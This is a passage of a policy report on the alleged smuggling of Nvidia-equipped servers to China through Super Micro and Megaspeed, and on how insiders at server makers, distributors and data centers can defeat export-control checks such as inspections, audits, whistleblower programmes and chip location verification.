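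Both findings could be correct even if every allegation in the indictment is true. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director until March. And prosecutors say Super Micro sold the servers to a permitted buyer, not a banned one, and that this buyer sent them on.

The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and "a selection" of other customers who had bought restricted products, but the company did not say how many other customers they examined or how they chose them. The company also disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. Technical support is relevant because its engineers handle serial numbers and sometimes learn where a broken machine is. The company has not explained what any of these employees did, so their violations may have had nothing to do with China.

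A previous investigation at Super Micro is a reason for caution. In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as the company's auditor, saying it could no longer rely on management. The board asked a new director, Susie Giordano, to investigate. She reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls or knew of possible diversion, although by the prosecutors' dates the alleged scheme was already under way.

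Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, reports that Ernst & Young had flagged those 11 transactions, so Giordano was not searching the whole business for suspicious customers. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*, adds that the company's disclosures about her findings did not mention China. She may have correctly answered the questions she was given. The later inquiry had the advantage of an indictment that pointed to one customer's transactions.

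Outside investigators can compel evidence that a board cannot. The grand jury subpoena that delayed Liaw's trial is for documents about him and the others in the indictment. A company can receive such a subpoena as a witness, so this one does not show that prosecutors suspect Super Micro itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, has asked for records about customers including Company-1. In July 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company. The August announcement mentioned neither the grand jury nor the detentions.

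### The Iran case of 2006

Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had sent servers, motherboards and computer cases there six times between September 2001 and March 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury Department, about $455,000 in all. The authorities did not charge Liaw, Liang or the third founder, Sara Liu.

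That case is twenty years older than this one and involved completely different products, so it is poor evidence that the company knew about Company-1. It is more useful as an example of how BIS decides what a company knew. BIS said that Super Micro's senior director of strategic sales "knew of, or had reason to know" about the embargo, and it charged the company with three counts of selling goods with knowledge that a violation would occur, among other charges. BIS evidently did not think it also had to show that the chief executive knew.

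It also counts in Super Micro's favour that it cooperated with the government and set up an export-control programme before the authorities brought charges. After that case, the company had every reason to know how goods can pass through a friendly country, and some of its staff did put Company-1's shipments on hold.

### Nvidia and the question of who was in charge

Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, so it can often say that another company dealt with the buyer. On 2 October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling.

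The pressure grew in November, when Jensen Huang acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang lost his post and regained it before facing Congress, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it planned to appoint a chief compliance officer who would report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Plans New Compliance Role as Lawmakers Scrutinize China Business* (2026).

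Four members of Congress then questioned Huang under oath for about 11 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine and a half hours the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales. In a November letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators put Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024.

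Huang testified that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Teter gave a different answer, which Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, paraphrased as "it really wasn't him", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Meeks concluded that nobody had really been in charge. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips.

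Nvidia's compliance team may be careful in its daily review of sales, but it still needs a senior executive who will refuse a large customer when the team has doubts. If the chief executive thought that was the general counsel's job, and the general counsel did not, the team may have had nobody to take its doubts to.

Teter's interview produced more detail about the checks themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) includes these points:

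- In 2025 Teter might not have regarded a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.
- He directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025.
- Since November 2026 Nvidia has blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's network, but it may not have told the server makers that supply customers in Southeast Asia.

Fifty chips would fill about six servers and cost a little over $2 million at the price Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded for a full rack. A customer could lose track of that many during a move between buildings. Their absence is still a red flag in the ordinary sense, because the reasonable response is to ask where they are.

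The possible failure to notify server makers matters more. If Nvidia didn't tell them about its earlier block on Megaspeed, that could explain the July 2025 order for 249 racks from Aivres.

Teter's October date also conflicts with Nvidia's public account and with the joint statement by the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department, which both date the block to June 2025. Teter may have been describing a second, wider order, or the committee's staff may have summarised him badly. The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary and had already criticised Nvidia, which is another reason to prefer the full interview. The committee has published a transcript of Huang's interview.

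### What the government told Nvidia

Nvidia's defence depends partly on what Washington told it. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). After Huang's interview, Meeks asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

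Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, so the absence of a letter helps the company less than it otherwise would. A request for records is not an accusation against the customer, but a supplier that receives one should ask itself why investigators want them.

Nvidia's senior people learned more during 2025. According to the committee's summary, Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed, and they discussed a Singaporean investigation into her. Teter found out about the meeting by email. He then spoke to Alice Huang and to a Megaspeed lawyer, and asked BIS enforcement officials about the American investigation. They replied that discussing an ongoing investigation would be highly unusual.

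A supplier has a legitimate reason to ask whether its customer is in trouble, but it also has a commercial reason to want the trouble to end. In this case, the chief executive had a personal reason too. Teter told the committee that one must consider the possibility that Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her. According to Mast, Teter said he had not known about the relationship when he approached the government.

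Accounts differ on whether the approach by Nvidia's lawyer affected the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it did. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection. These accounts could both be partly right, since a department can stop its own work when prosecutors take over. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports a source's claim that Nvidia cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators there turned to the FBI.

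The Justice Department has so far treated Nvidia as a witness in its smuggling investigations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia gave its answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). Huang said that the company has a global team that evaluates sales, carries out due diligence and identifies red flags. He said it had now created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed software to help detect smuggling.

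He no longer denied that smuggling happens, but said no company can stop it alone. On the central accusation, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. He had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Scott told Huang he could join the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China.

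The new posts address the confusion about who was in charge but do not show what the old arrangements missed. It also matters whom the new compliance officer can overrule. An officer who reports to the board as well as to Huang could at least take a disagreement with him about a favoured customer to the board. At Super Micro, the chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang, although the findings of the company's compliance review go directly to the independent directors.

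### Corporate failure or determined insiders?

Critics of the companies point first to their financial incentives. Super Micro earned revenue from every server that Company-1 bought, whether or not it stayed in Southeast Asia, and its leaders held large stakes in the company. Liaw and his wife owned 2.6 percent, and Liang and Liu owned 13.5 percent. A compliance officer who holds up a large order therefore costs her superiors money. If managers can get her holds lifted, the company has chosen sales over compliance, whatever its written policies. Nvidia faces a similar complaint, since it sold billions of dollars' worth of chips to a young company and its chief executive could not recall what checks it had made.

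Liaw's rank adds to the criticism, because it is awkward for a company to say that someone so senior deceived it. Brian Burke, a lawyer who has led many internal investigations, told Gerut that founders, senior managers and directors embody the "heart and mind" of a company, and that Liaw was all three.

Defenders reply that no compliance programme can fully protect a company from the people who run it. In their view, Super Micro's holds and audits show that its staff were looking for diversion, and deceiving them took forged leases and thousands of replicas. They can also argue that if such a company is punished and its holds are used as evidence that it suspected something, its lawyers may prefer a compliance department that never places them.

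That last argument has some merit, but the EAR already treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which addresses part of the problem. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and internal records could resolve much of it.

| Evidence | Would suggest a failure of the company | Would suggest that insiders deceived it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a hold | A superior ordered it while compliance still objected | Compliance agreed after receiving a convincing forged lease |
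| Pay | Bonuses rose with restricted sales, whatever the audits found | Managers gained nothing from the order or could lose pay over a violation |
| Choice of auditor | Sales managers routinely chose or accompanied the auditor | Someone broke the company's rules to influence the choice |
| Other customers | Unrelated sales teams accepted the same weak answers | The gaps appear only where the accused employees were involved |
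| Staff who raised doubts | Managers told them to drop the subject | Managers followed up and received false answers |

The allegation about forged leases supports the view that Super Micro was a victim, though its repeated trouble with auditors counts against it. The board's investigators should have seen emails about the holds, but the company published only their conclusions. The detentions make the question about other customers more pressing, because it would be harder to blame everything on Liaw's circle if different salespeople in Taiwan were involved in a separate diversion.

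Prosecutors will also want to see how Nvidia's leaders discussed Megaspeed in 2025, but some of those records may be gone. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang routinely deletes his messages. Many people do, and a long-standing habit would not show that he was hiding anything. But it would leave investigators more dependent on email and other people's phones.

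### Applying the test of knowledge

The EAR's test requires at least an awareness that diversion is highly probable, so carelessness alone is not enough. In the Singapore case, someone allegedly lied to Dell and Super Micro, and no public evidence shows that any employee of either company had that awareness.

Whether Super Micro was a participant in the sales to Company-1 depends heavily on what Liaw knew. If a jury finds that he knew where the servers were going, a court would very probably treat his knowledge as Super Micro's, since he was a senior executive selling its products and the company kept the revenue. Sun first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea to guilty in October 2026. His conduct could also be attributed to Super Micro, because he worked for it as a contractor and a company can be liable for its agents as well as its employees. Super Micro's lawyers would dispute that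 staging a customer's warehouse was part of his job.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, but they may still have a legal theory for doing so. They may be waiting for Liaw's trial, or they may think a company that cooperates and dismisses offenders deserves leniency. David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer, told Gerut that the worst outcome for Super Micro would be an internal investigation that the Justice Department did not trust.

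Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, accused Nvidia's Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". Under the narrower definition the Supreme Court set in 2011, a willfully blind person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who never thought about Chinese smuggling would not meet that definition, though he would be willfully blind in the chairmen's sense. Saying "I do not recall" 138 times, by the committee's count, also doesn't show what Huang was avoiding a year and a half earlier.

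He told the Senate that Nvidia had not sold to anyone it believed was diverting chips, but a company can lack that belief and still be aware of a high probability that a buyer is diverting them. The scope of his statement also depends on whether "customer" includes a company such as Megaspeed when it buys through a server maker.

The dates of the sales could resolve much of this. Little in the public record shows that Nvidia knew of specific suspicions about Megaspeed before May 2025. Sales that continued after the records request and the discussion of the Singaporean investigation would be much harder to explain. If Nvidia did cut Megaspeed off in June, it acted within weeks of the request. If it waited until October, prosecutors would want to know what it shipped to Megaspeed in between, directly or through server makers, and who approved the shipments.

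## What an insider changes for paperwork, customer checks and inspections

Prosecutors with subpoenas can reconstruct what a company's managers knew, but usually long after the servers are gone. Routine checks have to catch a diversion earlier, and they rely on records and access that the companies provide. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten such checks in September 2026. A "high" rating means a check is difficult to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get around it, and "low" means a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone.

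Site inspections, short-notice return requests, and timing-based location checks rated high. Customer checks, outside audits of those checks, and video inspections rated medium. Document tracing rated low, as did comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks against three kinds of opponent, all outside the seller: a well-resourced entity linked to a state, a company that buys through shell companies or intermediaries, and a firm that exists mainly to broker sales to forbidden destinations. Any of these might recruit a sales manager or a data-center engineer, but Avellar and Grunewald do not rate the checks separately for that case. They describe the ratings as their own judgement, not the results of tests. They also concede that most of their methods rely partly on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify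 the material they provide.

### Document tracing

An auditor compares the paperwork for a sample of chips, from the licence and end-use statement to the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. If everything matches, several firms' records agree, which is good evidence as long as the firms have no reason to lie for one another.

An insider makes the records less independent. In the Super Micro case, the waybills could have been accurate up to delivery at Company-1. After that, an auditor would have had to rely on Company-1's own account, which a manager at the server maker allegedly supported with false leases. An insider at a distributor could take an accurate invoice for a sale to a reseller and present the reseller as the final customer. At a data center, the person who signs the receiving log may be the only source for the claim that the servers arrived.

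End-use certificates are even weaker. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) classes them, along with letters of assurance, as buyers' statements about themselves, which a smuggler will readily sign. Carlson and Huneke warn that a seller who files such letters without scrutiny may still be liable if there were red flags. But a salesperson who wants a deal to go through may find a thick file of assurances useful for persuading colleagues.

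Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could review much of this paperwork on a BIS platform. That would make it cheap to check every shipment instead of a sample. The review could expose clumsy forgeries, such as a lease for a building with far too little power to run the chips, but false documents that agree with one another would still pass.

### Customer checks

A customer check can show that a real company with acceptable owners placed an order. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to collect the buyer's registration number, ultimate owners, executives and data-center addresses. Software would then search corporate records for links to blacklisted firms. The results depend on the quality of the data, and the software mainly looks for hidden ownership. A locally owned firm that plans to send servers on to China may have no suspicious owner.

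Sales staff often collect the buyer's answers, so an insider among them can decide what the compliance department learns. If the insider works at a distributor, the server maker may be screening the wrong company, because it knows only the reseller the distributor named. A seller who phones a data center to confirm a lease is relying on whoever answers to tell the truth. Compliance staff can reduce these risks by contacting the customer, the landlord and the electricity supplier directly, using contact details they found themselves. This takes time and will annoy some honest customers.

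Outside audits could also make it harder to skip the checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, exporters would file a report on every customer whose purchases passed a set threshold. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find customers the exporter had left out. An auditor could confirm that the seller had asked the right questions but couldn't confirm that the buyer's answers were true.

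Comparing a buyer's declared use with its usual business takes little effort and catches some crude fronts. It would have raised a question about Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in the Florida case, but it would be much less useful against a cloud company, which has an obvious reason to buy thousands of servers.

### Site inspections

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS arranges its inspections. Specialists choose a shipment, notify the foreign government, the company or both, and ask the exporter for shipping documents. An officer visits the site, writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

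Advance notice gives a dishonest host time to prepare. The request for documents could also alert an insider at the server maker, even if BIS has said nothing to the customer.

The officer needs to know which servers should be there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company upload its inventory, serial numbers, rack map and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. This saves time, but the company under inspection then supplies some of the information used to check it. Even without a reliable list, an officer can notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

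Avellar and Grunewald say that one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend comparing visitors' credentials with the names that the company submitted in advance. That would catch an impostor the company didn't know about, but a company involved in the deception could put the impostor on the list. They also recommend confirming that the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering, which doesn't depend on the host's word.

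### Video inspections and return requests

Video inspections save the inspector a journey. If the cameras are fixed, each is in view of another so that any tampering is recorded. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate to show that the pictures come from that device. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses fixed cameras to monitor nuclear material. If staff carry the camera, the inspector gives them unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

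Most of these precautions are designed to stop someone from substituting recorded or AI-generated footage, and they do little against genuine footage of a fake server. A visitor can ask to handle a machine, but a remote auditor sees only what the data center's employee points the camera at. Fixed cameras are more useful if they are installed while the real servers are demonstrably there, because they can then record a later removal. Avellar and Grunewald also mention laser scanners that detect movement around guarded equipment, so someone hiding a removal would have to deceive the cameras and the scanners at once.

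In a return request, BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that it was genuine and send it back. If the right chip arrived on time, it was probably in the country when BIS asked for it. If it didn't, BIS would investigate before concluding that it had been diverted, since a courier's mistake can also make a chip late.

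An insider at the data center could not hand over a chip for inspection if it was in Shenzhen. The check could still fail if the registry lists the wrong serial numbers or owners, or if staff at the office that receives the chip miss a replica or an altered serial number. BIS has no such registry for AI chips, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

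Return requests should cause owners little disruption. In a fleet of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacement each year, so data centers already have routines for swapping chips. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. But nobody has yet used return requests to enforce export controls, so their high rating is a prediction.

The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings and considers one insider at a time, with everyone else honest.

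| Check and rating | What it can prove | Whose honesty matters most | Insider at the server maker | Insider at the distributor | Insider at the data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document tracing (low) | Several firms' records agree | The firm reporting the final location | Gives the export clerk a false account of the customer | Presents a reseller as the end user | Signs for servers that never arrived |
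| Customer check (medium) | A real company with acceptable owners placed the order | The buyer and the seller's sales staff | Vouches for the buyer and withholds doubts from compliance | Approves a reseller without examining it | Confirms a false lease |
| Site inspection (high) | Particular servers were there that day | The host and the inspector | Warns the customer or influences the choice of company auditor | Warns the customer or withholds delivery records | Controls access and answers the inspector's questions |
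| Video inspection (medium) | Servers appeared to be there at that time | Whoever controls the room and camera | Tells the customer which servers the auditor will ask for | Withholds delivery records the auditor needs | Controls what the auditor sees |
| Return request (high) | A particular chip was probably nearby | The people who supply and keep the registry | Leaves serial numbers out of the registry | Reports the wrong owner | Can delay a return but cannot produce a missing chip |

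Inspections depend on both a complete list and an inspector who isn't on the customer's side, and neither can make up for the lack of the other. Insiders in two positions can therefore do more damage than the table indicates.

### How many servers to inspect

Suppose a customer should have 1,000 servers and 100 are missing. An inspector draws 30 serial numbers at random from the full list and asks to see those machines. The chance that each machine is present is 0.9, so the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing server.

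If the host has put a replica in place of each missing server, and a replica gets past the inspector 95 percent of the time, each draw has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the deception. This is the 10 percent chance of drawing a replica multiplied by the 5 percent chance that the inspector recognises it. Over 30 draws, the chance of catching at least one replica is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14 percent. To get back to a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to examine about 600 servers.

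Neither figure means anything if the host chooses the 30 servers.

In the alleged deception at Company-1's warehouses, by contrast, nearly every server on show was apparently a dummy, so even a single machine picked for inspection would almost certainly have been one. The August 2025 audit allegedly covered 2,107 units, so its weakness was the test that auditors applied to each machine rather than the size of the sample.

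Replicas of the same design have the same flaws, so an inspector who accepts the first dummy will probably accept the thirtieth. Examining more of them would therefore have helped him less than if he had a separate 5 percent chance of recognising each one, which would give him a 79 percent chance of catching at least one in 30. He would have learned more from a test that required one machine to switch on and identify itself than from checking another thousand serial-number stickers.

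### Does an inspection still deserve a "high" rating?

An inspection should not be rated "high" against an insider if the inspector arrives on an agreed date, visits the rooms the host has prepared and reads stickers. By Avellar and Grunewald's definitions, "medium" seems more accurate, because a sophisticated opponent has a way around the check. If the opponent can also influence who the inspector is, even "medium" seems too high.

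The high rating is easier to defend for the inspection that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, which includes testing the equipment and looking for altered labels. They also argue that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, because it makes evasion harder. The staging at Company-1's warehouses allegedly called for about 100 people, and cameras recorded some of the later work, so even an inspection that fails to detect missing servers can force the people hiding the diversion to create evidence.

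The expense may not deter them, however, because wages for 100 temporary workers are small compared with the value of the servers, which are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Better samples and better tests

Someone outside the seller and the data center should choose which servers to inspect, preferably on the day of the visit. That person could combine the server maker's list of serial numbers with the chip designer's, so that a single employee at the server maker couldn't remove a machine from both. This requires a shared database and some staff time, but no new technology. This method won't help if foreign resellers don't report who bought the servers from them.

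The choice of inspector deserves the same care. *Corruption in Customs* examines import declarations at Madagascar's main port, where official rules called for assigning them to inspectors at random. Declarations that weren't assigned randomly carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to find fraud in them and cleared them faster. Evading customs duties is different from diverting AI servers, but the pattern strengthens the case for not letting a seller's sales managers help choose the auditor.

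To detect replicas, the inspector could have some of the sampled servers switched on and ask their chips for attestation, a proof of identity that a chip makes with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Because attestation takes longer than reading serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading the numbers first and using attestation to confirm them. The inspector should check the reply with his own equipment, since a dishonest host could make a screen display anything.

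A server in a working data center can run this test with little disruption. A boxed server in a warehouse needs unpacking, suitable power and cooling, and someone who knows how to start it. If the warehouse can't provide these, the inspector could have a few randomly chosen machines moved, under continuous supervision, to a place that can. Even then, the test proves only that the chips were there that day.

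### Electricity and inventory records

Electricity records can help between visits. At about 10 kilowatts per server, 2,107 servers would draw around 21 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the electricity company billed for only a fraction of that, a claim that all of them were running would be hard to believe. Avellar and Grunewald mention power data as a way to estimate how much computing a cloud customer has used, but an investigator could also use it for this comparison.

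Electricity billing records cost little to obtain because the electricity company already has to bill someone. They can reveal large discrepancies, but ordinary changes in workload could hide the loss of 10 percent of the servers. A meter may also cover several tenants, other machines can account for the same power use, and servers in storage use no power. An inspector should get the records directly from the electricity company, because a dishonest data center could falsify its copy.

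Inventory reports can identify every server, but the operator writes them, so a complicit operator could falsify them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the reporting requirement that already applies to data centers BIS has approved in advance. Most well-run data centers keep an inventory anyway, so the main extra work would be preparing the reports and having BIS staff read them.

A dishonest operator can falsify a report, but he has to keep later reports consistent with it, and he can't easily claim afterwards that he didn't know what was in the building. If he reports 400 servers in June and an auditor finds 250 in July, investigators can ask about the other 150, and they know who signed the report.

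### BIS's staff and budget

BIS would struggle to do all this itself. Its annual budget was $191 million in June 2025, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025). The administration's request of $450 million for fiscal year 2027 would more than double that. A Senate report cited by Tom's Hardware counted 11 export control officers for the whole world. One of them covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where most of the suspected transit countries are.

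The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected only 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000, for post-shipment verification in fiscal year 2024. This rate is weaker evidence of lax enforcement than it looks, because most of the exports were not AI chips and many presumably did not need inspection.

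The follow-up on selected exports is more worrying. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification. The auditors found 99 of these cases still open, including 23 in which nobody had made the visit. After some visits with bad results, staff had neither opened an investigation nor put the company on a watch list. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the audit, partly because their case-management system could not send reminders.

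In an earlier audit concerning Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 files lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the main system. Staff later produced extra documents for 79 of them, but couldn't find even the trip report for seven. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the officer's photographs, so no second person could notice if a label in them looked wrong.

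BIS agreed with both recommendations in the China audit and with four of the six in the Russia audit. Better supervision would help even without more officers, but one officer for Southeast Asia can't make frequent surprise visits to data centers in half a dozen countries.

### Accredited auditors

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that private firms do much of the export enforcement. An importer of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve the audit plan and could penalise an auditor who failed to follow it. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS or TÜV, and new specialists could compete for this work. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt some sales from licensing if the importer hired an auditor.

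By the proposal's estimate, auditors would need to carry out about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, visiting large sites more often, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme, after a start-up period of two to five months.

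At 840 inspections a year, the budget allows about $3,000 for each. That seems low for a visit that includes switching on servers and checking their identities, but the programme would still be cheap at ten times the cost.

The detection estimate is less reassuring if a host can stage a site. In a simple model with randomly timed visits, a 95 percent chance of at least one visit in six months corresponds to an average of three visits. If each visit had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a staged site, the chance of detection would fall to about 26 percent. Better tests would raise that chance more than additional visits would.

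Critics can also object that the importer would be paying the auditor who is supposed to catch it. An auditor with a reputation for strictness might lose customers, and an inspection fee of a few thousand dollars is far less than a smuggler could offer as a bribe. An auditor who files a false report could lose its BIS accreditation, but only if BIS discovers that the report is false.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became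 more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

Under a similar arrangement for AI chips, BIS would assign the auditor, collect the fee and send a second auditor to a few of the same sites. This would weaken the competition between auditors that is supposed to encourage cheaper and better methods, but that seems acceptable, at least for large customers in countries with a high risk of diversion. Checking servers is easier to repeat than measuring smoke, because a genuine server that was there yesterday should usually still be there today.

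Rotation might help when an auditor has become too friendly with a customer. *Auditors and Corporate Governance* (Schelker 2008) found that American states that required auditor rotation had better credit ratings, although both very short and very long auditor terms had a negative effect. This is only indirect evidence about chip inspections, but it suggests that BIS should not replace auditors so often that they never learn to recognize a suspicious data center.

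Requiring an audit is not enough to prevent fraud. Sundgren's *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* examined very small Swedish firms that had failed and found no clear evidence that audits reduced fraud. However, auditors' resignations were associated with accounting fraud. BIS could therefore require auditors who resign or are dismissed by a customer to tell it why. Otherwise a customer could replace an auditor who suspected wrongdoing without BIS learning of the suspicion.

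### Rewards for whistleblowers

A deception on the scale alleged at Company-1 involves many people who could report it. Grunewald thinks employees of exporters, server makers, distributors, resellers and data centers are well placed to notice violations. Some people already come forward without a reward. An anonymous tip led to the Singapore fraud case, and an employee of Benlin Yuan's company helped agents in the Houston case without receiving any money.

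The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would let BIS pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects because of their information. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* adds that the fine must exceed $1 million, that people who are not US citizens can qualify, and that whistleblowers could sue employers who retaliate against them. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to a 22 May announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) says the bill was pending in the House in June. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

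Whistleblower rewards could be very large. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum penalty for diverting $510 million of servers would be just over $1 billion. If BIS collected all of it, a whistleblower could receive between $102 million and $306 million. An engineer who knows that a rack is empty would therefore have good reason to tell the US government before a manager replaces the missing servers.

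The programme is modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2010. Fines would pay for both the rewards and the running of the BIS programme, so it would need no separate appropriation. Since 1996, the median annual total of BIS penalties has been about $13 million, adjusted for inflation, which Grunewald thinks is enough to start the programme.

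Large rewards could also attract exaggerated reports, or lead employees to go to BIS before telling their own compliance department. To discourage this, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires sworn statements, bans people who file frivolous reports and rewards those who raise the problem internally first. But reporting internally first is risky if the person receiving the report is part of the scheme, so a whistleblower at a company with a compromised sales department needs to be able to go straight to the government.

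An insider who risks a job to report diversion could also wait years for the case to close. According to the Russia audit, BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. The bill would require faster review of tips, but BIS would need enough investigators to act on them.

Grunewald considers violations abroad the most serious problem. A small reseller in Malaysia may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay a large fine, so a reward of 30 percent of the amount collected could be nothing. Employees of large companies with American operations would have a much better chance of being paid than the warehouse workers who handle the boxes. BIS could persuade more of those workers to report if Congress also let it pay modest fixed rewards for information that leads agents to missing servers, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

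## What an insider changes for electronic location checks

An inspector who visits a data center depends on the staff who let him in and show him around. In an electronic location check, part of the evidence is how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a landmark server at a known place. Nobody at the data center can make the signal travel faster than light, but staff may be able to decide which chips take part.

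Brass and Aarne worked out how to apply this idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper for the think tank IAPS. They found timing the most promising method and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025).

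### How the timing works

The check relies on attestation, the proof of identity that a chip makes with its secret key. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key for each chip. Anyone with the public key can verify the chip's signature, but only the secret key can produce it. A check then has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
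3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and verifies the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. Software converts the time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the chip's declared location.

The signal has to travel out and back, so only half of the time counts toward the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

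Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign the reply. Since congestion can only slow a reply down, the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest result.

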